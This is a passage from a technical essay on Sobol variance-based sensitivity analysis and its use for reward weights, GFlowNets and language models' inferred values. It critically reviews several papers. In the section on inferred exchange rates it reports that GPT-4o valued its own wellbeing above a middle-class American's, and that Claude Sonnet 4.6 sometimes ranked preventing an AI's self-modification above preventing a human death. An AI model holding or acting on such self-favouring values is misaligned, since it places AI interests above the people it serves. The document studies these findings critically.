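A first-order estimate can also exceed the total-order estimate for the same parameter, as it did for w in the three-row example. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices*, point out that the usual pair of formulas allows this and argue for a more symmetrical pair that uses the swapped copies of both tables. For each row, let a be the change in output when parameter i in B takes its value from A, and let b be the change when parameter i in A moves in the same direction,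 from B's value to A's. The first-order index is proportional to the sum of 2ab and the total-order index to the sum of a² + b², with the same divisor. Since 2ab is never larger than a² + b², the first-order estimate can't exceed the total-order estimate. On the three rows above, this method gives 0.48 and 0.70 for w, which are inaccurate but possible. It needs N(2k + 2) runs in general.

Analysts can check convergence by doubling N and seeing whether the indices, or at least the conclusions drawn from them, stay the same. With a Sobol sequence, they can reuse the earlier runs because the longer sequence contains the shorter one. SciPy's documentation suggests N = 4,096 or more for three parameters, which means at least 20,480 runs. That is sensible for a fast formula, but many objectives take too much compute to evaluate that many times.

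None of these checks would reveal a mistake in the code, such as swapping the wrong column. For that, the analyst should run the same code on a function with known indices. A popular choice is the Ishigami function,

Y = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

with each input uniformly distributed between −π and π. The estimates in the table come from an example in SciPy's documentation with N = 1,024.

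| Input | Exact S | Estimated S | Exact ST | Estimated ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.314 | 0.316 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| x₂ | 0.442 | 0.438 | 0.442 | 0.443 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.003 | 0.244 | 0.242 |

The third input is the useful one for testing because its first-order index is 0 and its total-order index is 0.24, so code that confuses the two can't get both right. The constants also need checking, because the version in Puy and colleagues' package uses 2 and 1 instead of 7 and 0.1, which lowers the index of x₂ from 0.44 to less than 0.001. The 100-year example also works as a test. To three decimals, its indices are S_w = 0.276, S_ρ = 0.543, ST_w = 0.457 and ST_ρ = 0.724.

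### When the same weights give different scores

Some objectives return different scores for the same parameters because the program simulates random events or trains a system from a random starting point. This noise distorts the two indices in opposite directions.

Suppose every run adds independent noise with variance σ² to V. In Jansen's formula, two rows then differ even when swapping the parameter has no effect, so half the average squared difference rises by σ². In Saltelli's formula, the noise averages out of the products and leaves the numerator unchanged. The total variance, which is the denominator in both formulas, rises by σ². The table shows what the formulas would give with unlimited rows if the noise had the same variance as V itself, first with one run per row and then with the average of ten.

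| | No noise | Noise as large as V's variance | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_w | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| S_ρ | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| ST_w | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ST_ρ | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ST of a parameter with no effect | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The noise looks just like strong interactions. A parameter with no effect gets a total-order index of 0.50, so an analyst looking for weights that can safely stay at a default would not find any.

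Averaging ten runs cuts the noise variance to a tenth but takes ten times as many runs. The analyst can instead run the rows of table A twice, which adds only N runs. Half the average squared difference between each row's two outputs estimates the noise variance σ², which the analyst can then subtract from the numerator of each total-order index and from the total variance. The corrected indices will still be less precise than they would be without noise.

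Reusing a random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, can also help. If row j of A and row j of every swapped copy use the same seed, noise that simply adds to the score cancels out of the differences, and a parameter with no effect again gets an index of zero. The indices are then shares of a total variance that includes the noise, as if the seed were one more parameter. Using one seed for every run also removes the noise from the total, but the results then apply only to that seed.

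Reusing a seed across sets of weights works only if the seed produces the same random events each time. In a simulation of accidents, the same seed can make the same accidents happen under every set of weights. But when training a neural network, changing a reward weight alters the early updates and therefore everything after them, so two runs with the same seed may soon have little in common.

*A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) applies Jansen's formulas to a random model of this kind, in which each output is an estimate. It justifies this choice by their greater numerical stability and smaller variation between samples, particularly for strongly nonlinear models. But the formulas don't remove the bias, and any noise left in the estimated outputs still raises the total-order indices.

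### Screening and reusing old runs

If the objective is too slow for thousands of runs, the analyst can first screen out the parameters that hardly matter. Max Morris published the usual method in 1991. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each parameter once in random order without resetting the others, and divides each change in output by the size of the step. This path takes k + 1 runs for k parameters, and the analyst repeats it from other random starting points, typically for a total of four to ten paths. With ten parameters, ten paths take 110 runs, compared with 12,288 for Sobol indices at N = 1,024.

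The average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, measures a parameter's overall importance. With four evenly spaced values for each parameter and steps of two-thirds of the range, the averages for V approach 0.39 for the moral weight and 0.44 for the discount rate. The total-order indices rank the two parameters in the same order. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.37 for the moral weight and 0.42 for the discount rate, so the effect of each depends heavily on the starting point. Either an interaction or a curved effect can cause this, and Morris's method doesn't distinguish them.

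The averages are mainly useful for shortening the list of weights. They can't replace Sobol indices because they aren't shares of variance. With 30 weights, ten paths take 310 runs. If five weights remain, a Sobol analysis of those takes 7,168 runs, compared with 32,768 for all 30. The analyst should then test the discarded weights as a group.

An ordinary random sample, like the one Anderson and colleagues drew from DICE, can also give first-order indices without new runs. One method sorts the runs by a parameter, such as w, and pairs each run with the next. Paired runs have almost the same w and unrelated values of the other parameters, so they can replace the matching rows of B and A_w. Other methods average over several nearby runs.

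Costa and colleagues explain that these methods need only one ordinary sample, however many parameters there are, but their accuracy guarantees usually require the output to change smoothly with the parameters, whereas the two-table method also works when the output jumps. This favours the two-table method when the output is an agent's choice, because small changes in the parameters can switch the choice from one option to another.

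### Polynomial chaos

If the objective is slow, the analyst can fit a surrogate to a few hundred or thousand runs and apply the two-table method to that, with as many rows as needed. For one kind of surrogate, polynomial chaos, even that is unnecessary, because the indices follow directly from its coefficients. (The "chaos" here is an old mathematical term for random variation and has nothing to do with chaotic systems.)

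Polynomial chaos represents the output as a sum of polynomials, each multiplied by a coefficient. Apart from the constant, the polynomials are chosen to have mean zero and variance one, and every pair has zero covariance. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant's, for the same reason that the variances of the parts add up in Sobol's decomposition. The variance due to w alone is the sum of the squared coefficients for polynomials that contain only w, and the variance of the interaction is the sum for polynomials that contain both w and ρ.

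An expansion of V up to degree two has six terms. The constant is the mean, 0.158, and the term in w² is zero because V is linear in w, which leaves four other terms.

| Term | Coefficient | Squared coefficient | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in w | 0.0914 | 0.0084 | w alone |
| Linear in ρ | −0.1202 | 0.0144 | ρ alone |
| Quadratic in ρ | 0.0438 | 0.0019 | ρ alone |
| w times ρ | −0.0694 | 0.0048 | Interaction |

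The squares add up to 0.0295. Dividing by this total gives indices of 0.28 for w, 0.55 for ρ and 0.16 for their interaction, compared with exact values of 0.28, 0.54 and 0.18. The coefficients here come from exact integrals, but in practice an analyst would estimate them by regression on a sample of runs, which adds some error.

The surrogate's variance is 2.6% too small, and most of the missing variance comes from the interaction. The surrogate's indices still sum to one, so checking their sum does not detect the missing variance.

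For d parameters and polynomials up to degree p, the number of terms is (d + p)!/(d! p!). Ten parameters need 286 terms at degree three and 3,003 at degree five. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as terms, and preferably many more. If the two numbers are equal, the polynomial can pass through every training point exactly and still be badly wrong between them.

This is why the error must be checked on runs that the fitting didn't use. A good measure is the average squared error on those runs divided by the variance of the output. For the six-term polynomial it would be about 0.026. Dividing by the size of the output instead can be misleading, because an error that is tiny compared with the outputs may be large compared with the differences between them.

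Polynomials also approximate jumps poorly. If the output is the agent's choice of plan, fitting a surrogate to each plan's score and comparing the fitted scores is usually better, though the result may still be wrong where two plans are nearly tied.

### Estimating every share at once

With ten parameters, estimating all 1,023 variance shares by the usual comparisons takes 1,024 tables, which means more than a million runs when N = 1,024. Costa and colleagues' online algorithm instead updates all the shares after every comparison.

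The program starts with equal shares. At each step it picks a random set of parameters and runs the objective twice, keeping those parameters the same and redrawing the others. It compares the similarity of the two outputs with the similarity predicted from the current shares, then multiplies each share by a correction factor and rescales the shares to sum to one. No share can become negative, and the program doesn't need to store earlier runs.

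Costa and colleagues repeated their main tests 50 times on a smooth function of five inputs and a function of three inputs with a jump. The usual method used 500 pairs of runs for each subset of the inputs. When the new algorithm took 500 steps per subset, or 16,000 for five inputs, its estimates varied less than those of the usual method. With 500 steps in total, it was less accurate but in many cases still reasonably good. On the smooth function, methods that average over nearby runs did about as well as the longer version of the algorithm. On the function with a jump, they failed to find the correct indices, but the usual method and the new algorithm found them.

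The number of shares still doubles with each added parameter, and Costa and colleagues haven't yet tried the algorithm on realistic data. They also haven't established how the estimates are distributed around the true values, which would be the natural basis for confidence intervals. For an objective with ten or more weights, computing one first-order and one total-order index per weight will usually be a better use of the same runs.

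### Neural networks in place of polynomials

*Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) replaces the fixed polynomials with small neural networks that learn their shapes from the data. The surrogate has a constant, a part for each parameter and a part for each pair of parameters. A term stays only if it reduces the remaining error enough. The terms satisfy the same conditions as before, so squared coefficients still give the indices.

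The method is designed for outputs that vary over time or space, and it gives the indices as continuous functions of time or position. For V, it could produce the indices at every delay T from a single surrogate, without a separate analysis for each delay.

Corona Guevara and Hu tested it on five physics problems. The reference indices came from Monte Carlo estimates with 131,072 samples for the heated plate and 262,144 for the others.

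| Problem | Inputs | Training runs | Error in first-order indices | Training time | Monte Carlo time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation with a known solution | 2 | 512 | 0.2% | 1 minute | 1.6 minutes |
| Bending beam | 7 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 9 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Heated plate | 13 | 8,192 | 1.1% | 51 minutes | 5 days |
| Substance carried by a current | 6 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 2.9 hours | 14 hours |
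| Flow with a sharp front | 6 | 8,192 | 0.6% | 2.9 hours | 14 hours |

The time savings are partly due to the size of the reference samples. An analyst who needed the indices to only two decimal places would use a smaller sample, and the surrogate would save less time.

Each surrogate was also checked on 5,000 unseen runs. The surrogate for the equation with a known solution had the largest output error, 3%, but its indices were off by only 0.2%. For the heated plate, the outputs were accurate to 0.14%, while the first-order indices were off by 1.1%. A small error on unseen runs is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the indices are equally accurate.

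In the beam problem, Corona Guevara and Hu also tried a stricter threshold for keeping terms, which removed too many. The surrogate then underestimated the total variance and overestimated the index of the most important input. It also underestimated several total-order indices because it no longer included the interactions that contribute to them, but the ranking of the leading inputs did not change.

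On the same beam, polynomial chaos estimated the mean and variance well, but some of its indices were noticeably wrong even at degree seven, and higher degrees were unstable. The comparison is slightly unfair to polynomial chaos, because Corona Guevara and Hu fitted all 6,435 terms of the degree-seven version by ordinary regression to data from 4,096 beams and didn't test sparse versions, which keep only the useful terms.

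The surrogate also leaves out interactions among three or more parameters. In a product of three parameters, each independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the three-way interaction accounts for only 2.7% of the variance. The surrogate could miss much more of the variance when a pass mark depends on many weights at once.

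## When the weights shape a trained system

In most of the examples so far, changing the weights changes only the score. For an AI system, it can also change what the system does, and the indices depend on how much of that change the analysis includes.

The narrowest analysis rescores a fixed policy with new weights. A wider analysis re-optimises, finding the best policy for each set of weights. The widest retrains, repeating the whole learning process for each set and analysing the resulting system. In the DICE studies, Butler and colleagues rescored fixed emission cuts, while Anderson and colleagues reported an optimal carbon tax, which the solver had to find again for every set of inputs.

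Rescoring takes little compute. If the score is a weighted sum, the analyst records how much of each good the policy produces, then multiplies those amounts by any number of weight sets. Retraining takes the most compute, and its result also depends on chance.

The choice between a benefit of 1 to a person now and a benefit of 5·w·exp(−100ρ) in a century has only two policies, so all three analyses fit in one table. For retraining, suppose the trained agent randomly picks the worse option one time in ten, whatever the weights.

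| Analysis | Output | S_w | S_ρ | Interaction | Chance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore "always take the later benefit" | Its score | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Re-optimise | Score of the best policy | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Re-optimise | Which policy is best | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Retrain | Which policy the agent learns | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Rescoring the opposite policy, "always take the benefit now", would give no indices, because its score is 1 in every run. An analyst who rescored only that policy might conclude that the weights don't matter. In the last row, the weights have the same relative importance as before, but 42% of the variance would remain even if everyone agreed on them.

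### A continuous score and an abrupt switch

At a discount rate of 1%, the later benefit becomes the better choice when the moral weight w passes 0.54. Raising w from 0.53 to 0.55 increases the best policy's score only from 1.00 to 1.01, but it changes the best policy from helping a person now to helping a different being in a century.

This happens with any weighted sum. Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against a weight, and the best score at each weight is on the highest line. Where two lines cross to change which is highest, the best policy switches abruptly, but the best score is continuous and only changes slope.

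Kusari and How (2019), in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, used the fact that the best score changes continuously with the weights to avoid solving a problem again for every set of weights. In one test, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal worth 1 and lost a fixed amount for each step. They solved the problem for six step penalties from 0 to 0.5, then interpolated to predict the values for other penalties. The typical error was between 0.004 and 0.03 inside that range, and 0.22 at a penalty of 0.6, outside it.

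They also claim that the best value has a gradient with respect to the weights, and that policies therefore change smoothly. The two-policy example contradicts both claims. The best score has a slope of 0 below w = 0.54 and 1.84 above it, so it has no gradient at the switch. Their proof only limits how fast the value can change, which rules out jumps in the value but not sudden changes in its slope. Their grid also has different best routes for step costs of 0 and 0.5. Interpolated scores are still useful, but they predict behaviour least reliably near a switch, where a small error can rank the wrong policy first.

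Some agents do change gradually, because they choose at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse such an agent, which must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, raising the value of the task eventually makes the agent choose it almost every time, even where humans never reward that choice. Suppose the odds of choosing the task are exp(task score − conduct score) and the conduct score is 3. The agent chooses the task 12% of the time if the task score is 1, and 99.9% of the time if it is 10. An analysis confined to low task scores would find the weight on conduct influential, though the same weight has almost no effect when task scores are high.

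### Reward weights and training settings

Researchers who retrain systems under different reward weights usually change one weight at a time. *ProSR* (2026) trains a vision-language model to reason about space. It tested weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for each of two extra reward terms while holding the other at 0.10. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 68.5 to 69.3, and the paper concludes that its gains don't depend on a narrow choice of settings. As in any one-at-a-time sweep, no run set both weights low or both high.

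Other experiments give reasons to test such combinations. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated arms to reach for targets. Distance weights of 1 or less could cause failure with one formula for muscular effort, but only weights of 0.2 or less did with another. The effect of the distance weight therefore depended on the effort formula.

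*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) crossed five discount factors with three reward functions, the kind of test the warehouse study left out. Which pairing looked best depended on the output measured. Judged by running time, discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 with a rescaled reward were among the most robust settings for three of four problem sizes. On a second performance measure, a discount factor of 0.99 with a different reward did best.

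Functional ANOVA, the decomposition behind Sobol indices, can measure such dependence. Machine learning researchers already apply it to training settings such as the learning rate. They train systems under many combinations of settings, fit a surrogate model to the systems' performance, and divide the surrogate's variance among the settings and their interactions. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (2024) traces this use of functional ANOVA to Hutter and co-authors. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) applied it to three standard learning algorithms.

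The settings can include parts of the reward. In *Learning to Design RNA* (2018), an exponent in the reward formula was among the four most important individual settings, along with the learning rate, a regularization setting and the size of the network. The best exponent also depended on the learning rate. These results come from runs made while tuning the system, so good settings are overrepresented.

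The output in such a study has to be a fixed measure of performance, because each system's own reward changes scale with its weights.

A Sobol analysis of trained systems should also measure how much of the variance comes from chance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small learning tasks, then trained agents with five of those functions, using five random seeds for each. The evidence that the reward function mattered more than the seed was clearest in a task where an agent needs a key to open a door. But with only one run for each of the 25 combinations, the analysis can't separate interactions between reward and seed from the remaining noise.

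### Sobol indices for generative flow networks

The most direct application of Sobol indices to trained AI systems is to generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds objects step by step, such as molecules from fragments, and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three objects are possible, with rewards of 1, 2 and 7, it should produce them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, whereas an agent that maximizes reward would always produce the third.

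The name comes from a comparison with flowing water. The flow starts at the empty object and divides at each step, and the amount that reaches each finished object equals that object's reward. At every partly built object, as much flows out as flows in. The probability of a step is its share of the flow leaving the current object, and a neural network learns these shares.

Because of this rule, a GFlowNet responds gradually to changes in its reward. If two objects with rewards of 5.0 and 5.1 swap them, each one's probability moves by only one percentage point, whereas a maximizer would switch from one object to the other. Polynomials can approximate gradual changes, so success with GFlowNets is only weak evidence that the same method would work for a maximizer.

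In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an uncertain reward drive which decisions. In their main example, a GFlowNet picks a catalyst, a base, an aryl halide and an additive for a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. The reward is proportional to the yield predicted by a separate neural network.

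The uncertainty comes from that predictor. The team trained many versions of it, each on a different 30% of 4,599 measured reactions, and trained a GFlowNet on each version. They used 50 GFlowNets to fit the surrogate and 100 to test it.

Next they compressed the differences between the predictors with principal component analysis. This method finds the main patterns of variation in the predictions, so a few numbers can approximately describe each predictor. Five components retained 30.1% of the variation. For each option at each step, they then fitted a polynomial that uses the five components to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the option's probability and that of a reference option. They calculated the Sobol indices from the squared coefficients.

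| Decision | Options | Policy variance | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 4 | 71 | 1.00 |
| Base | 3 | 69 | 1.00 |
| Additive | 24 | 179 | 0.77 |

The policy variance measures how much the log-ratios differ between GFlowNets trained on different predictors. Coverage is the share of the test GFlowNets' probabilities that fell inside the surrogate's 95% intervals. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that a chemist can trust the choice of catalyst but should check the choice of additive with more experiments.

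### How well the chemistry result holds up

The comparison between 71 and 179 doesn't rely on Sobol indices, since an analyst could estimate both variances directly from the trained GFlowNets. The indices only divide each variance among the five components. A low index for one component therefore doesn't show that a decision is stable, although the paper sometimes interprets it that way.

The comparison also depends on whether the reported variances are averages or sums over the log-ratios, which is not stated. If they are averages, the additive is the less stable choice. If they are sums, dividing by the number of log-ratios (three for the four catalysts, 23 for the 24 additives) gives a variance per log-ratio of about 24 for the catalyst and 8 for the additive, which makes the catalyst the less stable choice.

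Log-ratios can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. If one GFlowNet gives an option a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the log-ratio changes by about 14, though neither will sample it in practice.

The team's test on molecules avoids the first of these problems, because each of its five positions offers the same 20 fragments. The variance was 28 for the linker, about 19 for the two scaffold positions, and between 14 and 18 for the two decorations. This is better evidence that the reward affects some decisions more than others, although it comes from a surrogate fitted to only 30 GFlowNets.

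For the chemistry task, the surrogate had 56 coefficients for each log-ratio and only 50 GFlowNets to fit them to. The team could still fit them by using ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.153, compared with 0.041 for a neural network and 0.027 for a Gaussian process. For comparison, the average probability of an option across the four decisions is about 0.09.

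Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues argue that the 70% of reward variation they discarded is mostly noise without a coherent effect on policy, and cite the high coverage as evidence. If the discarded part mattered, they reason, the surrogate would underestimate the spread and coverage would fall. This happened for the additive, where 95% intervals covered only 77%. Elsewhere the paper presents its four coverage figures as results for 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, which can't be right because a wider interval can't cover less. Coverage of 1.00 isn't ideal either, because it suggests the intervals are too wide.

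A stricter test compared the whole predicted distribution with that of the test GFlowNets for each of the 47 options, and none matched. The paper attributes this to the test's sensitivity. But with 100 test GFlowNets and the team's correction, the test detects a mismatch only if the two cumulative distributions differ by roughly 0.2 at some point, a large gap.

Two further limits would remain even with a perfect surrogate. First, the components are statistical mixtures. One component might combine higher predictions for some catalysts with lower predictions for certain additives, so a large index for it doesn't identify a number that a committee could discuss. Second, the calculation assumes that the components are independent, but principal component analysis guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

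An analyst studying moral weights could avoid the mixtures by using the named weights as inputs. A degree-three polynomial in four weights has 35 terms, so training 100 systems would be a reasonable start.

The second limit is that the GFlowNets can agree and still be wrong. The paper treats a stable catalyst choice as a real chemical signal. Suppose the laboratory's equipment overstated every yield for one catalyst by ten percentage points. Each 30% sample would contain the error, every predictor would learn it, and the GFlowNets would all agree on the wrong catalyst. Similarly, retraining a system on different samples of one group's moral judgements can't reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

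### Two indices that sum to 1.6

In another test, a GFlowNet drew causal diagrams of 11 signalling molecules, one arrow at a time. Its reward measured how well a diagram fitted a sample of 200 observations, and two components described how the samples differed. For the arrow from protein PKA to protein Erk, the paper reports indices of 0.945 and 0.670.

The two indices are total-order indices, as a figure caption in the paper confirms. They sum to 1.615, and first-order indices of independent inputs can't sum to more than 1. With only two inputs, the amount above 1 is the interaction, 0.615. The first component alone accounts for 1 − 0.670 = 0.33 of the variance and the second alone for 0.055.

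Most of the variance for this arrow therefore comes from the interaction between the two components, but the paper states that total-order indices sum to about 1 across its experiments and that interactions are negligible.

### A small language-like test

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also wanted to see whether their method could suit language models trained with rewards from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of reasoning. As a stand-in, they used a small recurrent network that writes five symbols from a 17-symbol vocabulary of digits, arithmetic operators and an end mark. They trained each reward model on 20 labelled examples drawn from 40 arithmetic problems.

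The surrogate was fitted to 30 GFlowNets and tested on 50. Two components retained 24.4% of the variation in reward, and the 95% intervals covered 68% of the test results on average. The component for the overall level of reward had the most influence on the first symbols, and the component for differences between problems became more important later. Late in the sequence, the GFlowNets split into two groups depending on their reward model, one with a high probability of stopping and the other with a lower probability.

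With 68% coverage, the intervals missed nearly a third of the results instead of a twentieth. The pattern of indices may still be roughly right, but the surrogate doesn't describe the full uncertainty. The systems tested are also far smaller than a language model. The reported 33,000-fold speedup compares sampling the surrogate with training another set of GFlowNets, and doesn't count the time spent training the 30 GFlowNets that the surrogate needs.

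### Language models have no written value formula

A large language model has no formula containing a moral weight or a discount rate, so an analyst can instead study the mixing weights of its training rewards or infer preferences from the model's choices.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyses a typical reward for models that handle images and text. The reward is a weighted sum of components, such as correct formatting and accuracy, each between 0 and 1. A Sobol analysis would vary these weights together, retrain the model for each combination, and measure its behaviour on a fixed test.

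Searches of preprints found no Sobol or functional-ANOVA study of the reward weights of a frontier language model. Some similar-sounding studies measure something else. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) calculates indices for 10,696 weights in a neural network and classifies 209 as relevant, but these weights are the network's connection strengths, not judgements about how much different goods matter. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) calculates indices for the inputs to a trained policy. These indices show what the policy responds to, but not how its reward shaped it.

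The number of training runs required is a likely reason for the gap. With four reward weights and N = 1,024, the two-table method needs 6,144 runs. A polynomial surrogate might need about 100, which is feasible for a small model but not for a frontier one. Nobody yet knows whether indices from small models would hold for frontier models.

### Inferring exchange rates and discount curves

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving $10 and global poverty falling by 10%. They presented each pair in both orders, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

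They then gave every outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best explained the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. These utilities fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

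Mazeika and colleagues obtained exchange rates by varying the quantity N of a good X, such as lives saved in a country, and fitting the curve U = a·ln N + b. Quantities of two goods are equivalent when their curves give the same utility. On this measure, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American.

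An exchange rate of this kind plays the same role as the moral weight w, but the logarithm makes it sensitive to small errors in utility. If both curves have a slope a of 0.5, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility difference of only 1.15, and an error of 0.35 in that difference would double or halve the rate.

To measure discounting, they offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued equally with $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the discount factor is 0.5. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's discount factors closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models, though the analysis excluded models without consistent discount curves.

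Mazeika and colleagues infer that these models give considerable weight to the distant future. But the evidence covers five years, and the shape of the discount curve matters far more beyond that. If the discount factor is 0.5 after five years, then after a century it would be 0.048 on a hyperbolic curve and about 0.000001 on an exponential one. The choices also concern money, which people discount partly because they could invest it, so these choices don't show how a model values future welfare.

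### Whether the inferred values are stable

Forcing a choice makes a model express a preference even where it would otherwise express none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on two answer scales. The model ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral answer, but consistently valued the lives equally when it had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models gave neutral or "depends" answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences when those answers were available. These results show that the answer format strongly affects the estimated preferences, but they don't prove that the models are indifferent, because a neutral answer may hide a slight preference.

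A model's exchange rates between outcomes also depend on the task it is doing when it compares them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smallest Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

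In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

The figure of 2.47 can't be used directly as the error in GPT-4o's tenfold exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities of goods. Some of the spread is also noise, because the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Still, an analyst who takes w from a language model's choices should include the context as another uncertain input.

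Using a moral weight also assumes that more of a good counts for more. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worse to better. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the model chose the outcome at least as often each time it improved. The table gives the share of comparisons with no reversal.

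| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, reasoning helped every model. The largest model did worse than the middle one, which weakens the claim that coherent values emerge with scale.

Inferred preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared 8,400 pairs of work samples associated with high-utility and low-utility outcomes and found no corresponding effect on the quality of models' work. The average utility gap was 2.18, a substantial difference on the fitted scale. An exchange rate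 inferred from a questionnaire may therefore describe a model's questionnaire answers better than the objective behind its other behaviour.
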